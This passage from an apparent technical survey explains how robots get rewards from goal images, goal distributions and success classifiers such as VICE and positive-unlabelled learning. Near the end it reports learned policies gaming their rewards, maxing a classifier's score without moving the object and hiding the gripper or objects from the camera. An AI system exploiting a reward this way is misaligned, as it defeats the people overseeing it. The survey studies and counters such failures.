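R = D(oₜ) − D(oₜ₊₁).

If a move reduces the distance from 5.0 to 4.6, the robot earns 0.4, and it loses 0.4 if it moves back. Without discounting, the rewards for an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the robot gains nothing by undoing its progress and repeating it. The vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt would also gain nothing under such a reward.

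VIP's first test was a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks filmed from three angles. A search program tried sequences of actions in the simulator and kept those with the highest VIP reward. It solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% with more search. With the other image encoders as the reward, more search often made results worse, because it found states that the encoders rated as close to the goal when they were not.

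The second test used a real robot arm and about 20 demonstrations per task. The policy learned to copy the demonstrations, with more weight on the moves that VIP scored as progress. The table shows the percentage of ten attempts that succeeded on each task.

| Task | Copying weighted by VIP reward | Plain copying with VIP's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 |
| Push a bottle | 90 | 50 |
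| Place a toy melon | 60 | 10 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 |

The reward clearly helped, although ten attempts is a small sample. Every policy also had demonstrations to copy, so the robot did not learn these tasks from a goal image alone.

*Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022) trained a similar distance function on another set of human videos. People in the videos often sit idle after finishing, so the network learns a nonzero distance from the goal frame to itself. The reward calculation therefore subtracts this distance, d(g,g), so that the reward is 0 at the goal.

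LIV extends VIP to goals described in words. It starts from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and trains on EpicKitchen, which has 90,000 captioned video segments of people cooking and cleaning. It keeps VIP's loss for images and adds a term that pulls each caption towards the final frame of its own video and away from those of other videos. This places sentences in the same space as images, and the reward is again how much closer each frame is to the goal than the frame before it. In one robot video, the distance to the goal rose while the arm lifted a hat higher than it needed to, so the score can reflect wasted movement as well as the final result.

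LIV's reward worked poorly in scenes unlike its training videos. Planning with it towards a goal described in a sentence succeeded only 1.3% of the time in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Further training on recordings from those environments raised the rates to 20.0% and 55.2%. Ma and colleagues also tested LIV on a real robot, but only to encode images and sentences for a policy that copied demonstrations.

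### Planning towards a goal image

These experiments, from 2018 to 2023, are now history. Many recent systems don't train a policy for the task at all. They train a world model on robot recordings and, when a goal image arrives, use it to plan:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents.
2. The planner proposes many short sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the latent that each would lead to.
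3. The robot carries out the start of the sequence whose predicted latent is closest to the goal's, then plans again from the new image.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) did this with robot arms in two laboratories where its model had not been trained. Over ten trials of each task per laboratory, the arms always succeeded at reaching, and they succeeded at the two versions of pick-and-place in 80% and 65% of trials. For pick-and-place, however, the user had to supply three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place.

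*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) used a single image of the final result as the goal. The largest model has 8 billion parameters and learned from recordings of 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, it succeeded at grasping 67% of the time, at lifting 50%, and at pick-and-place 27%. In a simulated pushing task, the robot started in the same pose it had in the goal image, so only the object's position differed. No model made progress on this task until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. All the models used the same encoder and distance measure, so the smaller ones probably failed because they could not predict how the object would move.

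Latent distance also gives little guidance far from the goal. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, found that beyond a certain point, a state one step nearer to the goal gets almost the same distance as the state before it. They left the world model unchanged and trained a small extra network on triples of states from recordings: a starting state z, a nearer later state and a farther one. Its loss is

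max(0, m + d(z, z_near) − d(z, z_far)),

which is 0 once the farther state is at least a margin m more distant. Across four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 32.7% to 63.0%. The planner has to apply it to the end of each imagined sequence. When it averaged the distance over the whole sequence, success at moving a cube fell to 4%, from 32% with ordinary latent distance, apparently because the arm has to spend time approaching and gripping the cube before the scene looks any closer to the goal.

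This distance is the same in both directions, as is VIP's, but real tasks are often harder to undo than to do, or the reverse. For example, putting a cup back on a shelf takes many movements, while knocking it off takes one. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) therefore learns a one-way measure of distance from the number of steps between earlier and later states in demonstrations. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) also got its best results from a distance that can differ by direction, though its training method is biased when actions have random outcomes.

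Randomness is a problem for planning too. Suppose a wall has two doorways, one of them blocked, and the robot can't see which. A plan to go through a doorway ends either beyond the wall or against it, and an ordinary predictor returns roughly the average of the two, a place where the robot would never end up. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replace the distance with a test of whether the goal is a plausible result of the plan. They add noise to the goal's latent, tell a network which actions a are planned, and measure how well it can restore the original:

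E(a|g) = Σ λ_τ E‖f(g_τ, τ | c, a) − g‖².

Here g_τ is the goal with noise level τ, c is the recent history, f is the network's reconstruction and λ_τ is the weight on each noise level. A low total means the goal is among the likely futures. At the highest noise level the goal is unrecognisable, so the network can only return the average future and the formula reduces to the ordinary latent distance.

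In a simulated version of the two-doorway problem, this method reached the goal in 86% of cases, compared with 38% for a standard planner using latent distance. On a real arm with five tasks, it completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image. A latent-distance planner with the same architecture and training data completed 60. The method completed 94 when given typed instructions instead of an image.

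### Comparing objects and their attributes

Another way to compare two images is to match their objects one by one, so that a cup counts as one object however few pixels it covers. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) gives each object its own part of the latent. On 108 robot-arm cases, each with one or two goals shown from three camera angles, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, which represents the image as a grid of patches. For placing objects, the rates were 76.7% and 0%. Separating the objects explains only part of the improvement, since a better predictor with the same patches reached 58.3% overall.

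Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, go further and describe the scene in words. A language model turns each observation into a list of objects with attributes, such as "mug; location: on the table; temperature: hot", and does the same for the goal. Each goal object k gets the score

maxᵢ [sim(dₖ,dᵢ) × average of sim(vₖ,vᵢ)],

where d is an object's name, v is the value of an attribute, sim measures similarity in meaning, and the maximum runs over the objects i in the current scene. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet and the mug is hot but still on the table. If "on the table" and "in the cabinet" have a similarity of 0.3, the mug scores (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, and it scores 1 once it is in the cabinet. The arm's position has no effect unless the goal mentions it.

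The tests covered 2,454 recorded attempts in five text-based environments, including household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The error measure is based on the correlation between predicted and true progress. It is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. A reward model trained only on the household tasks had an error of 0.21 on them but between 0.41 and 0.62 elsewhere. The object-by-object comparison, which had no such training, had an error 8% lower than that of a language model asked to score progress directly. The true progress of an expert attempt was defined as rising by an equal amount at each step, which is a rough standard. The observations were already text, so these results don't show how well the method would work if it first had to recognise the objects in a camera image.

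### Camera angles and look-alike states

Any measure computed from a camera image depends on where the camera is. Moving the camera slightly can change most of the pixels even when nothing in the scene has moved. Learned measures are less fragile, but on 4 of the 12 kitchen tasks, VIP's rewards did not closely track hand-written ones from any of the three camera angles. Adding a second camera can help. In simulated tasks, Hu and colleagues raised success from 15% to 46% by adding a view from the gripper to the fixed view of the table. On tasks that required grasping, success rose from 3% to 28%.

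States that look alike can also be many steps apart. A cup held just in front of the shelf may look almost the same as one standing on it. A learned step count can separate the two if the images differ at all. If the images are identical, as with a locked and an unlocked cabinet, any measure based only on the current image must give both states the same distance to the goal. The method of Shen and colleagues partly solves this problem because it updates its list of objects from the previous list and the last action. If the robot has just turned the key, the method can list the cabinet as unlocked even though nothing visible has changed.

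## What a goal image leaves unsaid

Even a robot given the exact position of every object in both scenes could detect every difference between the table in front of it and the one in the goal image, but could not tell from the image which differences mattered to the user.

### Four ways to misread a picture

A goal image includes incidental details, such as the lighting and the pose of the arm in the photograph of the cup. *RoboCat* (2023), which trained a robot-arm agent on goal images, cites such details as a reason visual goals are hard to learn from.

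*Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (Bui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared goal images with a sparser instruction on a real robot arm that pushed blocks around a table. One policy received a goal image, and the other received two points that the user clicked in the camera image to mark the block and its destination. To make each goal image, a person first performed the task and photographed the result. With three blocks on the table, only one of which had to move, the goal-image policy succeeded in 40% of ten trials and the clicked-point policy in 70%. Bui and colleagues suspect that the person sometimes nudged a neighbouring block while preparing the picture, which distracted the policy. But the nudges probably explain little of the gap, because it was already 25 points with a single block and no neighbours to nudge (60% and 85% over 20 trials).

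A picture also shows relations as absolute positions. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that packs items into a box. The user wants the items in the box wherever the box is, but a picture shows both at particular places on the table. If someone has since moved the box, the robot can't tell from the picture whether to pack it where it stands or to move everything back.

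Other things do not appear in the image at all. If it shows a closed cabinet and no cup, the cup may belong in the cabinet, in the dishwasher or in another room. Batra and colleagues suggest giving the robot a video of the finished scene, with camera positions chosen to remove such doubts. This takes the user little extra work, but each additional frame adds more incidental detail.

Finally, a picture of a red cup could mean that particular cup, any red cup or any cup at all. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same question about a mouse in a maze, which may want one specific piece of cheese or be satisfied with any. They argue that watching the mouse cannot settle this without a precise definition of the goal. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) settles it by convention for robots that search a building, so a picture of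 a couch always means that couch and not one in another room. But some objects, such as toilets, look so alike that only the surroundings show which one the user means. A fixed rule such as "ignore the background" would therefore not work, because the background is essential in some tasks even though it is noise in others.

### From a goal state to a goal distribution

The main fix is to replace the goal state with a *goal distribution*, a probability distribution over states that shows which end states are acceptable and how strongly the user prefers each. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) shows that this includes the older kinds of goal. A single goal state is a distribution with all its probability at one point. A region of equally good states, such as any spot on the shelf, is a uniform distribution over that region. A Gaussian, the bell curve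 extended to several dimensions, expresses a preference that fades with distance from a centre.

DisCo RL, short for distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning, trains one policy for many goal distributions. The policy receives the parameters of a distribution in place of a goal state, and the reward in state s is

r(s) = log p(s),

where p is the goal distribution. This differs from the success probability p(e=1|s) in the first section. It describes how often s occurs among successful states, and the two are proportional only if all states were equally likely to begin with.

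For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the reward becomes, after dropping a constant,

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The mean, μ, is the centre of the goal. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies among acceptable states and which features vary together. A deviation of a given size lowers the reward less in directions where the variance is larger. If every feature has variance 1 and varies independently, the formula reduces to minus half the ordinary squared distance to μ.

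### An item and a box on a line

Suppose an item and a box lie on a line, and the state is the pair (item position, box position). The item is in the box if the two positions differ by less than 0.5. The goal image shows both at 3, so the goal is (3,3).

If the penalty is squared distance, a packed box at 5 has a penalty of (5 − 3)² + (5 − 3)² = 8, while an item at 3 beside a box at 4 has a penalty of only 1. The robot would therefore do better by leaving the item outside the box.

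Now the user supplies three success examples, (1,1), (3,3) and (5,5), each with slight measurement noise. Their mean is still (3,3). Along the diagonal, where the item and the box move together, the squared deviations are 8, 0 and 8, so the variance is 16/3, or about 5.33. Across the diagonal, where they move apart, there is only noise, with a variance of, say, 0.01. The Gaussian reward divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction:

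r = −½ (a²/5.33 + b²/0.01),

where a is the deviation along the diagonal and b the deviation across it. The state (5,5) has a² = 8 and b² = 0. The state (3,4) has a² = b² = 0.5.

| State (item, box) | Item in the box? | Squared distance from (3,3) | Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (5,5) | Yes | 8 | −0.75 |
| (3,4) | No | 1 | −25 |

The order is now correct. The Gaussian still isn't quite what the user meant, because it gives higher scores to boxes near 3, where the examples happen to be centred. A perfectly packed box at 11 would score −12, about the same as an item at 3 beside a box at 3.7.

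### What goal distributions can express

Nasiriany and colleagues show that goal distributions can represent any reward that depends on the state. Given a reward r(s), define

p(s) = exp(r(s)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r(s)) over all states, which has to be finite. Then log p(s) = r(s) − log Z. The last term is the same in every state, so in episodes of fixed length it changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect which policy is best. If the reward also depends on the action, the state can include the most recent action.

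This proves that a suitable distribution exists, but not that anyone can find it. Writing down p(s) for a clean room is as hard as writing down r(s). Any one family of distributions also covers only some tasks. A single Gaussian has one centre, so if it has to cover "on the left shelf or on the right shelf", it gives the highest reward to the gap between them. Nasiriany and colleagues use a mixture of four Gaussians for tasks with several separate solutions. They handle camera images with a Gaussian over the latents of a variational autoencoder, the kind of compressed description covered in the previous section.

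### What the DisCo RL experiments found

The experiments were all in simulation. In the first group, the algorithm fitted a distribution to between 30 and 50 success examples for each of three tasks:

- A robot arm had to put a red block into a box and ignore three other blocks (a Gaussian).
- A cursor had to carry an object to any one of four places (a mixture of Gaussians).
- An arm had to move its hand to a fixed place, using images of 48 by 48 pixels with visual distractions (a Gaussian over latents).

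DisCo RL consistently did better than the event-based control of Fu and colleagues, which trains a classifier on the success examples and uses its output as the reward. The classifier often failed to learn anything, possibly because Fu and colleagues had developed their method with hundreds or thousands of examples. DisCo RL often did as well as an agent that received the true reward.

In the second group, a single policy had to handle several objects one at a time, for example by moving four blocks into a box. Each block had 30 to 50 pairs of states, and each pair consisted of a final arrangement and an intermediate state in which that block was already in its final place. A Gaussian fitted to these pairs captures that the block's position is the same in both states while the other blocks' positions vary. Given a new final arrangement, the Gaussian for each block produces that block's goal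 distribution in turn.

The policy completed many more of these steps than an agent that used hindsight relabelling and aimed directly for the final arrangement. But that agent had no intermediate examples, so the comparison partly measures the value of the extra information. DisCo RL also uses relabelling, replacing the mean with a state the agent reached and taking the covariance from another episode. Learning was slower without relabelling, especially without the new mean.

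### Examples that share an accident

A fitted distribution depends entirely on what varies between the examples. If the state includes the position of the robot's gripper as a third number, alongside the item and the box, and the user parked the gripper at 0 before taking each of the three photographs, then the gripper's variance is also 0.01. Stopping with the gripper at 1 carries a penalty of ½ × 1/0.01 = 50, twice the penalty for leaving the item beside the box. The robot therefore gets more reward for failing at the task with its gripper parked than for packing the box and stopping with its gripper one unit away.

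Squared distance from a single goal image would have given those two mistakes the same penalty. The extra examples made the accident count for more, because the fitted reward strictly penalizes any change in what stayed constant across them. A camera image can vary in thousands of independent directions, but three examples can differ from one another in at most two.

More photographs help only if the user changes the right things between them. If the gripper had been at 0, 6 and 0 in the three photographs, the variance of its position would have been 8, and the penalty for stopping at 1 would have been about 0.06.

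A user who knows this can choose examples that rule out the wrong interpretations. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) tested the idea with artificial teachers, which earned extra reward when Bayesian inference on their own demonstrations gave the correct goal. The learners took this into account when interpreting the demonstrations. This made the goals less ambiguous and learning faster, especially when there were few demonstrations. A human teacher would have to guess what the robot might misunderstand, which is hard for someone who has never thought of the gripper as part of the task.

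### Choosing the features by hand

The user can also state directly which features count. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) describe the state as a list of numbers and add a mask q, which has a 1 for every number that matters and a 0 for every number that doesn't. The distance to a goal g is then

d(s,g) = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)²,

where n is the number of 1s in the mask. An attempt succeeds if this distance is small enough. During training, the algorithm pairs each relabelled goal with a randomly chosen mask, so the same recording of a moved cube provides examples of reaching the cube's position, the gripper's position or both. Afterwards, the user can change the mask without retraining the policy.

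Vélez García and colleagues tested this with five learning algorithms on five object-moving tasks from OGBench. The average success rate was 24.5% when the goal was the full state, 55.0% with masks, and 60.6% when the goals were fixed before training to contain only the features the benchmark checks. In mazes where the state was just the position of a point, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%, as expected when there is nothing to ignore. The learned distances help explain the gain. In one successful attempt, the distance to the full-state goal stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its destination, because the robot's pose and other irrelevant numbers still didn't match.

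A mask works only if the state consists of meaningful numbers, which rules out pixels, and if someone knows which of those numbers matter. It also cannot express "the item is in the box" unless the state already includes the item's position relative to the box. Training on many masks can hurt performance. In a maze for a four-legged robot, the success rates of two of the five algorithms fell, one from 82% to 54% and the other from 61% to 30%. Masking a feature also leaves the robot free to disturb it, which is how side effects arise.

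### Contrast with states that are not the goal

A robot can learn which features matter by comparing successes with failures. Batra and colleagues propose doing this by letting the robot explore a room when it is tidy, then in other states that are not the goal.

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* applied a similar idea to photographs. Its real-robot experiments began with 122 tasks. Each task was a particular arrangement of two objects and had about 25 pictures of success and 45 of failure. The arm was in a random position in every picture, so its position could not help predict success. A classifier learned from these tasks what usually matters in an arrangement. It then needed only five pictures of success, and none of failure, for a new task.

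For the simulated rope in the same work, the training pictures varied the rope's colour and its place on the table but kept its shape nearly constant. The median error in the final shape was 0.27, half the error with pixel distance, while a reward computed from the rope's true position gave an error of 0.16. In a navigation task, the agent found the right object in 77.8% of trials, compared with 33.0% for pixel distance.

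The work of labelling moves from the new task to the earlier ones. The real-robot experiments required 5,490 labelled images, and most users find it unnatural to supply examples of failure. What the classifier learns also depends on how similar the new task is to the earlier ones. Its most common failure on the real robot involved unfamiliar objects lying nearby. A user who wanted the arm in a certain position would have trouble conveying this to a classifier that had learned from 122 tasks to ignore the arm's position.

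### Asking the user

In *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025), the user demonstrates the task once, and the robot compares the scene before and after. It then asks the user which of the changed objects matter, which of their properties matter, and what range of values is acceptable.

In one example, a user pours milk into a bowl. The milk carton also changes, but only as a means of filling the bowl, so the user leaves it out of the goal. The user might also have bumped the bowl while pouring, so its new position need not matter either. The user selects the amount of milk and accepts anything from 0.28 to 0.32 litres. The user also says that any liquid container will do, so the goal applies to a kind of object rather than a specific one.

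This took ten questions for one property of one bowl. In the worst case, the number of questions grows with the product of the number of objects, the number of properties per object, and the number of values needed to describe each range. The system reduces the number by asking only about changes, so it never asks about a condition that already held before the demonstration, such as the bowl standing upright. It also needs a prepared database of object types and their properties. It plans for each object separately, so it can fail when filling one container requires emptying another that also has a target.

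### Adding a sentence

A sentence such as "put any cup on the shelf and leave the plates alone" takes only a few seconds and resolves several ambiguities. But Bui and colleagues describe language as ambiguous about space, while goal images are often too specific. *FoAM* (2024) gives its policy both a goal image and an instruction to offset the limitations of each.

A program can also generate the goal image from the sentence and the robot's current view. If the program changes only what the sentence describes, the lighting and surrounding objects should match the present scene. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) gave fixed policies goal images from different generators. The policies' success had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with whether the image showed the right object in the right final state, and about zero with photorealism.

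Their own generator first marks where the object is and where it should end up, and its training penalises changes outside those two regions. In one simulated benchmark, a policy completed five tasks in a row 30.9% of the time with these images, and 4.4% with images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. The Google images did better in a second benchmark, which used single tasks. In chains of one to five tasks, goal images gave higher success rates than sentences alone. Generated images also introduce a new source of error, since an object that the generator invents or displaces becomes part of the goal.

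### Which feature the policy follows

Even a clear specification helps only if the policy uses the intended feature. Kabir, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldAug* with π0.5, a pretrained policy that follows written instructions. They trained it further on 480 recordings of a real arm moving one of eight objects, such as a green cube, onto a mat. They then surrounded the target with objects that shared either its colour or its shape.

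| Other objects on the table | Success with one (%) | Success with six (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different colour | 92.86 | 77.78 |
| Same colour, different shape | 85.71 | 20.83 |

The policy evidently relied much more on colour than on shape. A user who tested it only among objects of other colours might conclude that it had learned what a cube was. The training recordings included other objects of both kinds, so the policy had seen scenes where colour alone did not identify the target.

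*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a formal account of such errors. Let u be the intended feature, such as the shape and position of an object, and v another feature that usually accompanies it, such as a background texture. The policy should choose its action a from u alone:

P(a|u,v) = P(a|u).

Training can produce a policy that depends on v when v is easier to learn, even if u predicts the correct action better.

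In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a real bookshelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The two motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. In tests against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded 44% of the time, which rose to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data.

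These two robots learned by copying demonstrations and had no goal image, but their training data were ambiguous in the same way as a set of photographs with the gripper always parked at 0. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that more data reduces the problem only when it adds the relevant variation. Removing the misleading input, such as by switching off one camera, can also help, but other tasks may need that input. Kabir and colleagues propose using a policy's failures to decide what to record next. In their case, this would mean recording more scenes with objects of the same colour but different shapes. They have not yet tested whether this works better than adding objects on a fixed schedule.

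## Training a success classifier from examples

Unlike a fitted goal distribution, which describes where the successes lie, a success classifier learns the boundary between success and failure, so it needs examples of both. The user can photograph successes, but training also requires a source of failures.

The simplest recipe has three steps:

1. The user collects states s with labels y, which are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
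2. A neural network g learns to predict the label. Training minimises the sum of −y log g(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − g(s)) over all the examples.
3. The user freezes the network, and a policy trains by reinforcement learning with the reward r(s) = log g(s).

Here g(s) estimates the success probability p(e=1|s). The logarithm turns a probability of 1 into 0, the highest possible reward. It turns 0.5 into about −0.7 and 0.01 into about −4.6. Singh and colleagues observe that the log-probability often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which can guide a robot that has not yet succeeded.

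### A success probability of 1.0 for an unsolved task

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes how a frozen classifier failed as the reward for a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier's output rose to 1.0, but the object was not on the marker. The policy had found a way to move the arm that was unlike any failure in the classifier's training data. Since the reward was already at its maximum, pushing the object could not increase it.

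To prevent this, the user would have to supply failures from every part of the space that the robot might visit. This is difficult because failures vary much more than successes do. Random behaviour is an easy way to collect failures, and Fu and colleagues used it for the fixed classifier in their experiments, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. But an arm that moves at random rarely reaches the odd positions that a trained policy will find.

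### VICE: negatives from the current policy

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps retraining the classifier on whatever the policy is doing. The user supplies success examples and no failures. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It runs the current policy and records the states and actions.
2. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator, with the user's examples as positives and the new recordings as negatives.
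3. It updates the policy to increase the reward computed from the new discriminator.

If the policy finds a strange arm position that the classifier scores at 1.0, the classifier's next round of training includes many copies of that position as negatives. The position's score then falls, and the policy has to find other states that score well. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images while another learns to detect them.

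The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s,a) = p_θ(s,a) / (p_θ(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The network p_θ(s,a) estimates the probability of success, up to a constant, and π(a|s) is the probability (or density) that the policy gives to action a. The reward is

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = log p_θ(s,a) − log π(a|s).

For example, if p_θ is 0.3 and π is 0.1, then D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The last term gives more reward for actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps it trying different actions.

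The formula includes π because the policy affects how often an action appears among the negatives. Without π, the network would have to give a good action a low score simply because the policy takes it often. The correction is incomplete because it accounts for how often the policy takes an action in a given state, but not for how often it visits that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their negatives are therefore a biased sample.

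### Success at every step, at one step, or at any step

In event-based control, the user also chooses when success should happen. Fu and colleagues call this choice a *query*. The ALL query requires success at every step, which suits a task like keeping a robot balanced. The AT query requires it at one chosen step, and the ANY query requires it at least once.

ALL is ordinary reinforcement learning with log p(e=1|s,a) as the reward and a bonus for varied actions. AT is the same, except that only the chosen step earns the reward. ANY needs a new equation for the value of an action:

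Q(s,a) = log( p(e=1|s,a) + p(e=0|s,a) E[exp V(s′)] ).

The task can succeed now, or fail now and succeed later. The term exp V(s′) is the chance of success from the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. If the chance of success is 0.2 now and, failing that, 0.5 later, the total chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and Q is log 0.6.

Fu and colleagues warn that the corresponding equation for ALL makes an agent seek risk when its actions have random results. For training, they therefore use a second derivation that scores the paths the policy took. If pₜ is the probability of success at step t, a path's score is the logarithm of 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… under ANY, and of p₁p₂p₃… under ALL.

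A hard throw sends a block through the target and out the other side, while a short toss leaves it near the target. The table gives the probabilities before taking logarithms.

| Throw | Success probability at each of four steps | ANY | ALL | AT the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard throw | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
| Short toss | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.0081 | 0.3 |

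The hard throw is better under ANY, and the short toss is better under the other two. Fu and colleagues saw this difference when a simulated arm learned to throw a block. With ANY it tended to throw the block through the goal, and with ALL it made a short toss that ended close by. The average distance from the goal was about the same (0.61 and 0.59), but the closest approach was 0.25 with ANY and 0.36 with ALL. The closest-approach figures varied by about 0.2 over five trials, so the change in behaviour is stronger evidence than the gap between them.

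ANY also makes the agent more dependent on the classifier, because a single false positive anywhere in the episode is enough for a nearly perfect score.

### What VICE achieved

In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with the fixed classifier and with an agent that received the true reward, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. They used three simulated tasks: a point had to cross a small maze, a four-legged robot called Ant had to crawl to a place 3 metres away, and in Pusher an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The maze and Pusher agents worked from 64 by 64 pixel camera images. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, so lower is better.

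| Task | Success examples | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | 1,000 | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | 500 | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, Ant ended about as far from its goal as it had started, or farther. In the pushing task, the policy raised the classifier's score to its limit without moving the cylinder to the target, much as in Singh's example.

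VICE did better than the true signal on two of the three tasks, probably because the discriminator's estimate can rise before the agent reaches the goal region. On Pusher, VICE worked about as well as a hand-written reward based on distances. In the maze, the true signal was enough and gave the best result.

The drawback is that few users would want to arrange and photograph 10,000 successes, and in this version of VICE each example must also include an action.

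### When the policy's successes count as failures

VICE labels everything the policy does as negative. This is nearly always correct early in training, but once the policy starts to succeed, the algorithm labels those successes as failures too.

The effect is clearest in a classifier without the π term, where the score for a correct position falls as the robot improves. Suppose 20% of the user's photographs show the cup near the middle of the shelf, and training uses equal numbers of positives and negatives. If the policy puts the cup there 1% of the time, the best possible classifier gives that position a score of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 0.95. When the policy puts it there 20% of the time, the score is 0.5, and at 60% it is 0.25.

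In theory, this process can converge. If the policy reproduces the examples exactly, every state scores 0.5, so the reward no longer favors any change to the policy. In practice, the discriminator has a limited set of examples and can still pick up on accidental differences, such as the lighting in the user's photographs. It then gives a low reward to everything the robot does, even when the robot succeeds.

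Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, measured this in adversarial imitation learning, which uses the same rule for negatives but takes its positives from whole demonstrations. A simulated arm had to lift a banana-shaped object. The discriminator recognised its training demonstrations throughout, but its scores for unseen successful demonstrations fell as training went on. It was evidently memorising particular demonstrations and losing the ability to recognise success.

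### Treating the policy's states as unlabelled

Xu and Denil treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, instead of labelling them all as failures. *Positive-unlabelled learning* can then train a classifier from this mixture and a set of known successes.

The method needs an estimate of η, the share of successes in the mixture. Suppose the policy has produced 1,000 states and η is 0.3. The algorithm first computes the total error from labeling all 1,000 as failures. That total is too high because about 300 of the states are successes. The algorithm can't identify those states, but it can estimate their contribution by computing the same error on the user's examples, which are known successes. Subtracting that contribution leaves an estimate of the error on the roughly 700 real failures.

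As a formula, the loss is

η E_P[−log g(s)] + E_U[−log(1 − g(s))] − η E_P[−log(1 − g(s))],

where E_P averages over the success examples and E_U over the unlabelled states. The first term rewards the classifier for accepting the examples, and the other two estimate its error on failures.

Because of the subtraction, the last term goes to minus infinity as g(s) approaches 1 on the examples, so a large network can reduce the loss without limit by memorising them. A real error can't be negative, so Xu and Denil keep the estimated error on failures from falling more than a small margin below zero.

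On the lifting task, this version continued to recognise both training and unseen demonstrations, and the policy became nearly as good as the expert. With an ordinary discriminator, the policy learned nothing unless the training images were heavily altered by cropping, flipping and colour changes, and even then it did worse. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, the policy trained with the new loss did much better than the alternatives but did not match the expert. On a simple walking task, every method did well.

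The method's weak point is its sensitivity to η, because the classifier rejects almost everything if η is too low and accepts almost everything if it is too high. The correct value also increases as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed, and a value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) used the same loss on fixed recordings and also set η to 0.5 throughout.

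Xu and Denil also used the method to check a learned reward model. The positives are the states on which the reward model was trained, and the new classifier estimates whether a state is similar enough to them for the model's prediction to be reliable. If not, the reward is set to 0. Without this check, the lifting policy learned to move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the model continued to give a high reward after the arm had dropped the object, and in the stacking task the arm hid all the objects from the camera. With the check, lifting worked about as well as with the true reward. However, a good new solution may also get no reward if it looks too unfamiliar.

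### Asking a person about selected states

Singh and colleagues get some of the missing labels from the user, who judges the images that the classifier rates most likely to be successes. At fixed intervals, the robot picks one state from those it has visited since the last question:

k = argmaxₜ log g(sₜ).

A common alternative is to ask about the states on which the classifier is least certain. This worked less well because most of these states are failures that do no harm.

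The questions cover only about 0.1% of the robot's data, so Singh and colleagues combined them with VICE, which uses the rest as negatives. An image joins the positives if the user accepts it and otherwise stays among the negatives.

The accepted image also stays in the pool of negatives, so the conflict remains. But with 81 positives, about 6,200 recorded states, and equal numbers drawn from each pool, the image appears as a positive about 75 times as often as it appears as a negative. Other successes that look like it may then score higher too.

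Two further changes made the method practical on a real robot. It reuses old recordings, whereas the original VICE needed fresh data for every update and often millions of steps. It also samples the missing actions from the current policy, so the user has to supply only images. To keep the reward from jumping between failure and success, the classifier also trains on blends of failure and success images. A blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7.

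The robot learned three tasks from camera images, with 80 success examples per task. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials, in per cent.

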